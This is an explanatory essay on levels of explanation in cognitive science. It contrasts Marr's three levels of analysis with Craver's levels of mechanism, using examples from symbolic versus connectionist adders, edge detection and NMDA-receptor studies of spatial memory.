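# Levels of mechanism and levels of analysis in explaining cognition

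## What "level" means and why the dispute over neural networks turns on it

People who study minds, brains and computers usually sort their explanations into levels. A psychologist who describes how a child adds two numbers works at a higher level than a physiologist who records from the child's nerve cells, and a programmer works at a higher level than the engineer who lays out the chip. The word "level" is useful partly because it leaves so much open, but people who use it have to say what kind of thing they are sorting into levels and what puts one thing above another. Writers have given very different answers to both questions.

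Two meanings of "level" matter most in explanations of thinking. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of analysis, which are three kinds of question about a single information-processing system: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what material carries out that procedure. The philosophers William Bechtel and Carl Craver developed the idea of levels of mechanism, in which a working whole is at a higher level than the working parts that make it up. The two schemes are easy to confuse because, in both, going down a level brings you closer to the physical details. The confusion matters in a long argument over whether artificial neural networks are a new theory of the mind or only new machinery for an old one, and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

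### Two ways to build an adder

The old theory, called classical or symbolic, holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, and that simple symbols combine into complex ones much as digits combine into numerals. ACT-R, a theory of human cognition by the psychologist John Anderson, is a well-developed example. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) divides knowledge into stored facts, such as 3 + 4 = 7, and if-then rules that act on the facts and goals currently in memory.

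*Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) shows that six such rules are enough to add numbers column by column, provided that the student already knows the single-digit sums. To add 36 + 23, the student begins with the goal "add two numbers". Only one rule fits that goal, and it sets a new goal of working through the columns. A second rule picks out the rightmost column. The digits there are 6 and 3 and the carry is 0, so a rule for totals below 10 writes a 9. The same two rules then handle the next column and write a 5. When no columns remain, two more rules end the task. The sixth rule, for carrying, isn't needed here, but for 36 + 27 it would write a 3 under the right-hand column and carry a 1 to the next. The rules apply to whatever digits are in a column, not specifically to 36 or 23, so six of them can handle numbers of any length.

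Anderson intends rules like these to describe people. When college students solved equations such as X + 4 + 3 = 13, they spent roughly 400 milliseconds on each of the first three symbols. Anderson attributes about 300 of those to seeing and encoding the symbol and about 100 to firing one rule. The next symbol, which needs two rules in the model, took about 500 milliseconds. The fit is suggestive, but nobody timed a rule directly, and the division into 300 and 100 is Anderson's interpretation of the totals.

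A connectionist network contains simple units joined by weighted connections. In the basic plan described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit multiplies the activation of each unit that sends to it by the weight of the connection, then adds up the results. In many networks, the unit comes on only if the total reaches a threshold. If a weight is negative, activity in the sending unit inhibits the receiving unit.

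Five such units can add two binary digits. Two input units represent the digits, on for 1 and off for 0. Both connect to a middle unit with weights of +1, and the middle unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. It then switches on an output unit for the twos place. A second output unit, for the ones place, has a threshold of 0.5 and receives +1 from each active input and −2 from the middle unit when it is active. With one input on, the ones unit receives 1 and comes on, so the answer is 01. With both inputs on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off while the twos unit comes on, giving 10, the binary numeral for two. With the right weights and thresholds, the network adds correctly without any written instruction about carrying.

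People seldom set the weights by hand. A training procedure starts from random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's output for each example with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. One influential network of 1986, by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs in about 200 rounds of training. During training it produced forms like "broked", a kind of mistake that children also make. Critics replied that it did badly on some regular verbs it had not been trained on, where a rule would have helped. The label "connectionist" has since gone out of fashion, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the techniques as very widely embraced, and today's language models are enormous networks of units and trained weights.

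### The implementation claim

In 1988, when enthusiasm for networks was high, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist networks, where they succeed, only implement a classical architecture. In a classical architecture, representations have parts that are themselves representations, and processes respond to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionist networks don't compete with the classical theory of cognition, just as a new chip doesn't compete with the program that runs on it.

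Some connectionists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls them implementational connectionists. They hold that the mind is a neural network and also, on a more abstract description, a symbolic processor, and they want to find out how a network could implement the symbolic processing. Radical connectionists think that symbolic processing was a bad guess about the mind and want to abandon it. The 1988 paper challenged them to explain why human abilities are related in an orderly way (somebody who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John) without just rebuilding a classical system out of units. Several modellers offered networks as answers, but in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder found it generally unclear whether those networks met the challenge. This is partly because many networks include elements of symbolic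 processing, and it is hard to say when such a mixture counts as a mere implementation.

Calling a network an "implementation" of a set of rules places it at a level below them. Suppose the six rules for column addition and a trained network were both proposed as the procedure by which a child adds. They would compete, and evidence for the network would count against the rules. If the network is instead a level below the rules, they no longer compete, because both descriptions can be true of the same child. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of a DEC machine and an IBM machine, which have different circuits. When the two run the same program, they argue, it would be misleading to say that they compute in different ways. On this view, a discovery about the circuits does not change the account of the program. Whether a network "only implements" the rules therefore depends on what the lower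 level is, how it relates to the higher one, and whether facts about it can ever force a change in the higher-level theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that anyone who argues about the architecture of the mind has to specify a level. But they introduce the idea with a series that runs from quarks through atoms, molecules, rocks and rivers up to galaxies, where the individuals at the higher levels are generally very large. That ordering does not obviously carry over to programs and machines, since an IBM computer is not a tiny constituent of the program it runs.

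### One thing described twice, and a thing with parts

Consider a bronze statue of a horse. It has the shape of a horse, and its atoms lie in certain positions. These are two properties of one object, and it has the horse shape by having its atoms arranged as they are. Philosophers call this relation realization. Craver, in *Levels*, gives the condition that most accounts of it share: one and the same thing has both properties, and it cannot differ in the realized property without differing in the realizing one. Nobody can change the statue's shape and leave every atom where it was. The reverse fails, since a polish moves some atoms and the horse remains a horse. A marble statue could have the same shape too, with no bronze in it at all. (Philosophers also dispute whether a statue and its lump of material are one object or two. Craver leaves that puzzle aside, and nothing here depends on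 it.)

A car engine illustrates composition, the relation between a whole and its parts. A spark plug is a smaller object inside the engine, rather than the engine itself described in more detail. The plug makes sparks, while the engine turns a shaft, and the plug can keep sparking when the engine stops for lack of fuel. A whole can therefore change its behaviour while one of its parts carries on as before, whereas the statue's shape cannot change unless the arrangement that realizes it changes too. Composition also gives the whole abilities that no part has alone. In Craver's example, two toothpicks laid across each other can act as a lever, although neither can do so by itself.

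Both relations are present in the same engine, and people confuse them. The joint activity of all the parts, arranged and working as they are in a running engine, realizes the engine's running, while the activity of any one part is a component of the running. The phrase "what the parts do" can refer to the joint activity or to the activity of individual parts.

The same slip affects talk of causes. People often say that the spark plugs cause the engine to run. Craver traces this to an ambiguity in how we describe what a mechanism does. If "running" means the whole process from fuel to motion, the sparking is part of that process, and an event does not cause a process it is part of. If "running" means the outcome, such as a turning shaft, the sparks do help to cause it. Causal language is awkward for realization from the start, because the arrangement of the bronze does not bring about the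 horse shape as a separate, later event.

### Size, stage and control

Three other uses of "level" are common enough to cause confusion. One ranks things by size, so puffins and porcupines share a level, and hydrogen and oxygen atoms share a much lower one. Parts are never bigger than their wholes, so levels of composition roughly match levels of size, but size doesn't define them. A five-millimetre louse on a thirteen-metre grey whale is much smaller than the whale but isn't part of it. Things of very different sizes can also act on one another, as the louse and the whale do.

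"Level" can also mean a stage of processing. Visual signals travel from the retina to a relay station deep in the brain and then to the visual cortex, and the early part of that route counts as "low-level". The retina comes earlier in the route than the cortex, but it is neither a part of the cortex nor a finer description of it. The word is used the same way for artificial networks, whose units are usually arranged in layers between input and output. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes connections that send signals back "from higher to lower levels", where "levels" means layers. A unit in a late layer receives signals from units in earlier layers but is not made up of them, so the layers are not levels of composition.

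There are also levels of control, where the higher item directs the lower, as a major directs a corporal. Psychologists who speak of "executive function" mean something like this. The major does not contain the corporal, and the two are separate agents who affect each other causally. Stages of processing are also separate things, with the earlier affecting the later.

Cognitive scientists have added their own schemes. *Leveling the Field*, by Kersten, West and Brook, compares those of Marr, Bechtel, Pylyshyn and Newell. Before his paper with Fodor, Pylyshyn had distinguished semantic, symbolic and biological levels. These levels are vocabularies, and he kept them apart because some regularities can be stated in one but not in another. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, described layers of components in which each layer is built from the one below, so components are larger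 and slower at higher levels. He took those layers to be a property of nature. Kersten and colleagues put Marr at the opposite end from Newell, because Marr's levels are ways of investigating a system, and they place Pylyshyn and Bechtel between the two. So two researchers can agree that the brain "has levels" when one is talking about the brain and the other about how to study it.

### Two meanings of "computational"

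The word "computational" also needs care, because Marr's computational level concerns only which function a system computes and why that function suits its task. For an adding device, a description at this level includes the fact that the output is the sum of the inputs and the reason the task calls for a sum, but not the steps the device takes to compute it.

Many philosophers and scientists use "computational" more widely, for any process that is medium-independent, meaning that very different materials could carry it out. Addition is medium-independent because transistors, relays or beads on a wire can all do it, whereas digestion requires particular chemical reactions. In this wider sense, the six rules and the five-unit network are both computational at every level, although neither describes Marr's computational level, since each lays out a procedure. The wider sense also makes the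 dispute over networks less stark, because a connectionist can reject symbols and still hold that the mind computes.

Distinguishing these meanings leaves two questions open. The first is whether the claim that neural networks merely implement symbolic thought gets its support from Marr's levels of analysis or from levels of mechanism. The second is which scheme fits the explanations that interpretability researchers now give of AI models, which also have levels, from single units up to the behaviour of the whole model.

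## Marr's three levels of analysis

Marr developed his levels after losing faith in a line of research he had once pursued. In the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists who recorded from single nerve cells found many that responded to something a person could name. In 1953 Horace Barlow found that one type of cell in the frog's retina fired most vigorously when he moved a small black disc quickly back and forth. A frog that sees such a disc often turns, jumps and snaps at it, so Barlow took the cells to be "bug detectors". David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys that responded to edges and bars at particular orientations, and in 1972 Charles Gross and two colleagues reported cells that seemed to detect hands. That same year, Barlow proposed as a "dogma" that a description of how single cells respond and influence one another is complete enough to understand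 what the nervous system does.

In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr recalls being caught up in this excitement. His 1969 theory explained the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells of one type could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, it disappointed him because it didn't help anyone program a mechanical arm. He saw the same gap in the findings about vision. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of your grandmother would show that the brain contains such a cell, but not how to make one out of the cells that feed into it or why a brain should have one. Marr thought that anyone who really knew the answers could program them on a computer, and the discovery of hand detectors had not enabled anybody to program one.

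Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where people were trying to make computers see and finding it much harder than they had expected. Edges that matter to a person often produce no usable change of brightness in an image, while textured surfaces produce many meaningless changes. Marr concluded that researchers also needed to analyze the task itself, separately from the cells or programs that carry it out. In the conversation that closes his book *Vision* (1982), he agrees with Barlow that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but objects that Barlow's dogma leaves out the task. He compares studying neurons alone to studying feathers alone, because the shapes of feathers make sense only to somebody who knows some aerodynamics.

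### Three questions about a cash register

Marr introduces the levels with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers to a single number, so (3, 4) goes to 7. However the numbers are written, their order and grouping make no difference to the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it. The register should add rather than multiply because addition meets the shop's requirements for a bill. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and one who buys an item and returns it should also end up paying nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately.

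Marr says it is a theorem that these rules define addition. That depends on how one reads the rule that sorting goods into piles and paying for each pile separately should not change the total. Marr glosses it as associativity, the property that grouping makes no difference, but other operations are associative too. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would have all four abstract properties, yet it would charge about 4.50 for goods priced 3 and 4. A customer who paid for the two items separately would pay 7 and notice the difference. The shop's rule therefore excludes this register, but only because separate payments already add up. The argument for addition depends on this fact about money and customers, which nobody could discover by examining the inside of the machine.

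The algorithmic level covers the representation the device uses and the procedure that turns input into output. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of 2. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. That procedure would be useless for Roman numerals, which have no columns. Decimal digits can also be added in more than one way, such as from right to left, as the six ACT-R rules do, or by adding every column at once and handling the carries afterwards.

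The implementational level covers the physical device. In the examples from *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991), a digit might be a position on a ten-notch metal wheel or a pattern of voltages in a circuit. Marr points out that a child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. He also describes a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

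Many procedures can compute the same function because the function specifies only which output goes with which input, not the steps in between. Many physical systems can carry out the same procedure for a similar reason. Column-by-column decimal addition, for example, requires something that can be in ten distinguishable states and pass on a carry, and both a wheel and a circuit can do this.

### "Coupled, but only loosely"

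Before Marr settled on three levels, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) listed four "nearly independent" ones, with separate levels for mechanisms, such as adders and memories, and for the hardware that makes them up. In this account, the problem determines the computation, the hardware largely determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrates how mechanisms affect the choice of algorithm with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory will use a step-by-step algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works in parallel.

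Marr calls the levels "coupled, but only loosely". Hardware still affects which procedures are practical. He points out that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, and that this makes parallel procedures far more practical in a brain. But an algorithm can be wrong even if the computational theory is right. When experiments on human observers counted against their first algorithm for seeing depth with two eyes, Marr and Poggio replaced it and kept the computational theory unchanged.

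On Marr's account, different facts need explanations at different levels. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical machinery. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but Marr thinks few people would accept an explanation of the flipping that failed to mention that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

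### Finding an edge

An early task in vision is to find where the light intensity in an image changes sharply. For a row of six points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, subtracting each value from the next gives the first differences 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, which peak where dark meets bright. Subtracting neighbours again gives the second differences 0, 40, −40, 0, and the edge is where these change sign, between 40 and −40. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, build their theory on the same equivalence for continuous images, where the second derivative of intensity crosses zero wherever the first derivative peaks.

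Real images are noisier. If the row reads 10, 12, 10, 50, 48, 50, the second differences are −4, 42, −42, 4, with three changes of sign, and only the middle one marks the boundary. Marr and Hildreth therefore smooth the image first, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve, or Gaussian, which best balances evening out fine variation against drawing only on nearby points. They write the whole operation as ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the image, G is the bell curve, ∗ stands for averaging around every point, and ∇² is a two-dimensional counterpart of the second difference. Because ∇² favours no direction, one filter can find edges at every orientation. They repeat the operation with wider and narrower bell curves and treat zero-crossings that coincide as evidence of a single physical cause.

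At the computational level, the formula specifies what the system computes, but not why a change of sign is useful for vision. It is useful because light reflected from a scene often changes sharply along the boundaries of objects. The light can also change sharply at creases, markings and shadows, which Marr and Hildreth describe as localized, unlike ripples spread over an area. If every surface shaded gradually into the next, the system could still perform the same computation, but it would be of little use for finding objects.

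The algorithmic level covers the input, which is an array of grey values, the output, which is a set of short line segments with positions, orientations and contrasts, and the procedure that turns one into the other. Instead of subtracting neighbours twice, a system could also multiply three adjacent values by 1, −2 and 1 and add the results. For the third point in the tidy row this gives 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, as before. At the implementational level, Marr and Hildreth proposed that cells in the relay station between retina and cortex carry the filtered image, and that some of the cells Hubel and Wiesel had described detect the zero-crossings. Cells could approximate the filter by taking the input from a narrow excitatory region and subtracting the input from a wider inhibitory one. A digital camera's processor could do the same calculation with voltages.

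The computational and algorithmic levels are harder to separate here than for the cash register. Marr offered the formula as a precise specification of what the retina does from a computational point of view. But if the task is to find edges, taking second differences looks like a method, which would place it at the algorithmic level.

### What goes into the computational level

Marr's readers disagree about how much belongs at the computational level. Many take it to describe the task by what the inputs and outputs represent, such as light intensities and edges. On that reading, explanation starts only at the algorithmic level, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the name "computational" misleading. Shagrir and Bechtel reply in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that neuroscientists already knew that cells in the visual cortex were sensitive to oriented lines before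 Marr offered any computational theory, so a theory that only restated this would be trivial.

The philosopher Frances Egan takes the computational level to be a mathematical theory. It specifies the function, such as ∇²G ∗ I, which would be the same even if the numbers had nothing to do with light. On this view, talk of edges is a "gloss" that connects the mathematics with the ability that the theory is meant to explain. According to Egan (2018), the system's states literally represent the function's arguments and values, which are its numerical inputs and outputs.

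Shagrir and Bechtel accept that the mathematics gives Marr's "what", but argue that his "why" requires facts about the environment. Their main example is matching the images in the two eyes. If each eye sees four dots, there are 16 possible pairings of a left dot with a right one, and only 4 are correct. Marr and Poggio's theory allows only matches in which each dot has at most one partner and the displacement between partners varies smoothly almost everywhere. These conditions are justified by facts about the physical world rather than by anything in the two images. A point on a surface is in one place at a time, and matter holds together in objects with mostly smooth surfaces. A system that computed the same function would not find the right matches if the objects around it were covered in spikes.

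Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, extend the argument beyond vision with the neural integrator, a brainstem network that helps to move the eyes. The network converts signals that code eye velocity into signals that code eye position by integrating, which amounts to keeping a running total of many small movements. It must integrate to point the eye correctly because the eye's position is itself related to its velocity by integration. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second, for example, ends up 2 degrees from where it started. The same relation helped researchers discover the function. Recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and theorists inferred that the network integrates. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, gives the general form of the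 explanation, which is that relations among the representing cells resemble mathematical relations among the things they represent.

Marr's text supports this reading, since he calls the question of why the register adds "the other half" of the level. The reading is also closer to Egan's view than it first appears. In Egan's precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, the theory has an "ecological component" that explains why the capacity succeeds, and Egan denies only that this explanation has to treat the capacity as representing anything in the world. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, replies that computation and content may be more interlinked than that. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the content of the states belongs in the theory, rather than whether the environment matters.

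Shagrir and Bechtel also think Marr was too casual about how one discovers the task. He relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that objects are solid, but experiments are often necessary. Work on the mechanism can also correct a computational theory by changing its description of the task. After Marr's death, researchers found two pathways of visual processing beyond the first visual area of the cortex, one concerned with what an object is and the other with where it is or what one can do with it. "Vision" turned out to cover at least two tasks that nobody had separated before. The cash register example obscures this kind of correction because the machine's designers knew from the start what it was for.

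### Realization or perspective

Marr says that hardware "realizes" an algorithm but does not say what that involves, and Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* lists this among the unclear points of Marr's account. Craver understands realization as the relation between a bronze statue and its shape. On this reading, the three levels are three descriptions of the same whole system: the hardware realizes the algorithm, and the algorithm, in the right context, realizes the computation. It would be odd to say that the algorithm causes the computation, just as it would be odd to say that the statue causes its shape. Context matters because the same procedure can carry out different computations. The base-10 logarithms of 1000, 10 and 100 are 3, 1 and 2, so a device that subtracts 1 from 3 to get 2 is dividing 1000 by 10 to get 100 if its numbers stand for logarithms.

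Bechtel and Shagrir describe Marr's levels as three perspectives on a mechanism, which need not correspond to three layers in the world. The computational perspective concerns the environment that determines what the mechanism has to compute. The algorithmic perspective concerns how the mechanism encodes information and how its operations fit together, while the implementational perspective concerns its parts and what each does. They defend the algorithmic perspective with a pattern from cell biology in which two components inhibit each other. Models of this pattern behave as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input falls well below that strength. This holds for a wide range of components, so a list of the components in one cell would not reveal it.

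Craver's reading works well for the register's procedure and its wheels. When a wheel turns past 9 and moves its neighbour on by one notch, that movement is itself the carrying. The reading works less well for Marr's "why". The rules of fair shopping are not a property of the register, so no arrangement of wheels could realize them. The perspectival reading can accommodate these rules, but it explains less about how the three answers are connected. On either reading, Marr's levels differ from levels of mechanism, where going down a level means going from a whole to one of its parts.

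### Grain and context

Pylyshyn's semantic, symbolic and physical levels are a close variant of Marr's. Applied to the register, they would yield separate descriptions in terms of numbers, numerals, and wheels or voltages. McClamrock treats the two schemes as near equivalents, but Shagrir and Bechtel argue that Pylyshyn merges Marr's top two levels and then adds a semantic one. The semantic level is about what the symbols stand for, and it has no obvious place for Marr's question of why this function suits the task.

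McClamrock's objection applies to both schemes. Going from "it adds numbers" to "it adds digits from right to left and carries" makes two changes at once. It breaks one operation into smaller steps, which is a change of grain. It also describes the symbols by their form instead of by what they stand for, which is a change of context. The context can change while the grain stays the same, as when machine language is translated into assembly language. Machine language consists of the raw numbers that a processor works on, and the same number can be a command at one place in a program and a quantity to be added at another. Assembly language replaces these numbers, almost one for one, with labels for their roles, which makes the roles visible without making the steps larger or smaller.

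McClamrock adds that a system can have any number of layers of grain. One can describe a computer by the accounts it is preparing, the program in a high-level language, the machine code or the logic gates. If Marr's three levels were a count of such layers, he would be assuming that brains have no nested layers of processing, and McClamrock sees no reason to assume this. Marr probably didn't intend such a count, since he writes that there are "several levels" at which one needs to understand the register and that it is "perhaps most useful" to think in terms of three. The objection that he conflates grain and context is harder to answer. In the edge detector, for example, taking second differences is a method when one asks how an animal finds edges, but it is a function when the question is what a layer of cells contributes.

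McClamrock keeps Marr's levels as three questions that one can ask about any layer of processing. They ask what steps the procedure follows, what its parts contribute to the system, and what carries out its simplest steps. In column addition, one such step is finding that 6 + 3 = 9. A child might do this by recalling the sum or by counting on from 6. Counting on is itself a procedure with simpler steps, so one algorithm can be implemented by another, with nerve cells several layers further down. McClamrock concludes that there is little point in arguing over which of two models occupies "the" algorithmic level, as the psychologist Donald Broadbent did with Rumelhart and McClelland.

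## Levels of mechanism: parts, wholes and relevance

A digit wheel in a cash register only turns and pushes its neighbour. Adding takes several wheels linked in the right way. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In the register, the entities are the wheels, their activities are turning and pushing, and the phenomenon is adding.

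Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. The wheels of a working register weigh the same when they are loose in a box, because their total weight is the sum of their individual weights, regardless of arrangement. Craver imagines someone rebuilding a hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, as a bust of the Dalai Lama. The bust would have the same mass as the hippocampus but could no longer process information.

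### Which parts count

A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and the parts that matter are those that contribute to it. Craver's example of a dog, Spike, has a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of about equal length. These are parts of Spike, but they don't help explain how he runs or digests. In another of Craver's examples, Eric plays on a championship pool team. The muscles that guide his cue contribute to the team's victory, but his hair does not, even though it is also part of him.

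Craver builds this into his criterion for being at a lower level. Let S be a whole and ψ-ing be what it does, and let X be something smaller and φ-ing be what that does. Then:

*X's φ-ing is at a lower level of mechanism than S's ψ-ing if and only if X's φ-ing is a relevant spatiotemporal part of S's ψ-ing.*

"Spatiotemporal part" means that X's φ-ing takes place within S's ψ-ing, in space and in time. "Relevant" means that X's φ-ing contributes to S's ψ-ing, which philosophers call constitutive relevance. A part that meets both conditions is a component.

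The criterion ranks activities, and it ranks objects only by what they do. A bell that rings when the register's drawer opens is a component in announcing a sale but not in adding. Components also don't have to be discrete objects. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, consists of the tip of one cell, a patch of the next cell and the gap between them. Craver treats these as one thing because together they pass on a signal.

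### From a maze to a molecule

Craver's main example is spatial memory. At the top of the hierarchy, a rat or mouse learns its way around a maze. One component in that activity is the hippocampus, which forms something like a map of the animal's surroundings. Forming the map depends on changes at synapses. After a burst of rapid stimulation, a synapse can transmit more strongly for a long time, which neuroscientists call long-term potentiation, or LTP. One component in LTP is the opening of NMDA receptors, protein channels in the receiving cell's membrane. The hierarchy could continue down into the chemistry that lets the channels open.

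To find out whether a part belongs in such a hierarchy, scientists usually interfere with something and see what else changes. In 2007 Craver turned this practice into a test, mutual manipulability. X's φ-ing is a component in S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing (a bottom-up experiment);
3. some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing (a top-down experiment).

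Experiments in both directions are necessary because either alone can mislead. When a person performs a mental task, blood flow increases in the active parts of the brain, so a top-down experiment would detect the increase. But preventing the increase does not stop the person from performing the task, so Craver concluded that the extra blood flow is not a component of the mechanism for performing it.

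In the best-known bottom-up experiments on spatial memory, researchers block NMDA receptors. Richard Morris and his collaborators injected a blocking drug, D-AP5, into the fluid-filled cavities of rats' brains and put the rats in a large pool of opaque water with a hidden platform. *The 1980s*, a history of research on the receptor, reports that over five days the treated rats took much longer than untreated ones to learn where the platform was, and spent much less time in the correct quarter of the pool. They had no trouble learning to tell things apart by sight in another test, which suggests that the drug had not simply harmed their vision or their learning in general.

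A drug in the brain's cavities can spread, so these results could not show where the receptors mattered. Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, therefore used mice bred to lack a gene for the NMDA receptor in the main cells of CA1, one area of the hippocampus. They found no NMDA currents and no LTP at CA1 synapses in the adult mice. The mice had impaired spatial memory but learned nonspatial tasks normally.

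A companion experiment examined the hippocampal map of space, in which many cells fire mainly when the animal is in one place. McHugh (1996), in *Impaired Hippocampal Representation of Space in CA1-Specific NMDAR1 Knockout Mice*, recorded from 112 of the main cells in five normal mice and 198 in five mice without the gene. Cells in the second group still responded to place, but less precisely, and pairs of cells tuned to overlapping places no longer fired together. The recordings from normal mice also illustrate a top-down experiment, in which researchers have an animal explore and record what its cells do.

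Whether a part is relevant depends on exactly what the animal is doing. *A Role for Calcium-Permeable AMPA Receptors in Synaptic Plasticity and Learning* compares 16 normal mice with 12 that lacked a piece of a different receptor in CA1. Both groups trained with a visible platform and swam shorter distances to it as the days went by. On the sixth day, the experimenters removed the platform for 60 seconds. Normal mice searched mainly in the quarter of the pool where it had been, while the others searched all four quarters equally. The missing piece seems relevant to remembering the platform's location, but this experiment gives no sign that it is relevant to swimming to a visible platform.

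Later work has weakened the evidence for the bottom level of Craver's hierarchy. *Can N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Hypofunction in Schizophrenia Be Localized to an Individual Cell Type?* explains that the genetic tool used in 1996 acts on most excitatory cells in the hippocampus and neocortex, far beyond CA1. Blocking NMDA receptors in the hippocampus can still impair performance. In *Molecular mechanisms for the destabilization and restabilization of reactivated spatial memory*, mice that received the blocker there before each session performed worse on both days of training. But the effect depends on prior experience. According to *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition*, rats that had practised without the drug could later learn a platform's location in an unfamiliar laboratory with their receptors blocked. In *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors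 and Arc Protein*, pre-trained rats learned a new location under a blocker but did not remember it 24 hours later.

These results are not easy to reconcile. The receptors may help an animal keep a memory overnight, or they may help it learn what to do in a water maze. "Spatial memory" covers both, so the claim that NMDA receptors are a component in spatial memory is too vague for any one experiment to settle.

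### Levels are local

Craver's criterion compares a part only with the wholes to which it contributes, so levels exist only within a particular mechanism. The hippocampus is neither above nor below one of the kidney's filtering units, because neither contributes to what the other does. A cell can be at a lower level than the hippocampus that contains it, but this doesn't put cells in general at a lower level than organs, since a cell in the hippocampus is not a component in anything a kidney does.

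On Craver's view, researchers have to discover how many levels a mechanism has by finding out which parts contribute to its activity, which of those parts' own parts contribute to theirs, and so on. Even in one brain, the number may differ between spatial memory and vision. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam had instead divided the whole of nature into six layers, from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and organisms to societies, with a science for each.

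The philosopher Lindley Darden pointed out a problem with saying that two components of a mechanism are at the same level whenever neither is part of the other. Suppose a cash register has a keypad and a set of wheels, and one wheel has a peg that pushes its neighbour. The keypad and the set of wheels are both components in adding, and neither is part of the other, so they share a level. So do the keypad and the peg, for the same reason. But the peg is part of the set of wheels, so the keypad shares a level with two things that are on different levels from each other. Craver accepts this result and concludes that being at the same level has no significance in his account. What matters is whether one thing is a component in what another does.

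### Wholes, parts and causes

A mechanism can do things that none of its parts can do, as when two toothpicks act as a lever. Craver considers this so ordinary that it is hardly worth mentioning. An ability of the whole would be mysterious only if its parts, their activities and their organization could not explain it even in principle. Craver calls that "spooky" emergence and thinks that levels of mechanism give it no support. They do allow for causes at higher levels, since a mouse can do things its receptors cannot, such as find a platform.

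However, things at one level do not cause things at another. A process and its parts do not cause each other, as with the running engine and the spark plugs. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, speaking a sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half. Similarly, LTP does not cause NMDA receptors to open, because their opening is part of LTP.

People still say things like "learning the maze made those receptors open". Craver and Bechtel would split such a claim into two, neither of which requires a whole to act on its own parts. The causal claim is that putting the mouse in the pool caused it to search. The constitutive claim is that the searching and learning consist partly of cells firing and receptors opening.

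### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Mutual manipulability seems to require what this rules out. Craver took his idea of an intervention from James Woodward, who holds that X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X can change Y. An ideal intervention on X affects Y only through X. If it also affected Y in another way, a change in Y would not show that X had caused it.

In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that nobody can intervene ideally on a whole to change its parts. If a mouse's learning changes, something in the mouse's brain must change too. Whatever changes the learning therefore also changes some of its components, and it doesn't do so through the learning, because wholes do not cause changes in their parts. Condition 3 therefore cannot be met. If such an intervention were possible, Woodward's theory would imply that wholes do act on their parts, which Craver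 denies.

Craver and colleagues reply by treating the activity as a process with a beginning and an end. When someone taps the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. Between the tap and the retreat, a sensory neuron named ALML fires. The top-down experiment doesn't have to act on the whole retreat at once. It acts on the beginning, by tapping the head, and then measures both the neuron and the end result. This and two bottom-up experiments show that the neuron is a component if:

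- tapping the head while the neuron is silenced changes or prevents the retreat;
- stimulating the neuron makes the worm retreat;
- tapping the head makes the neuron fire when the worm retreats.

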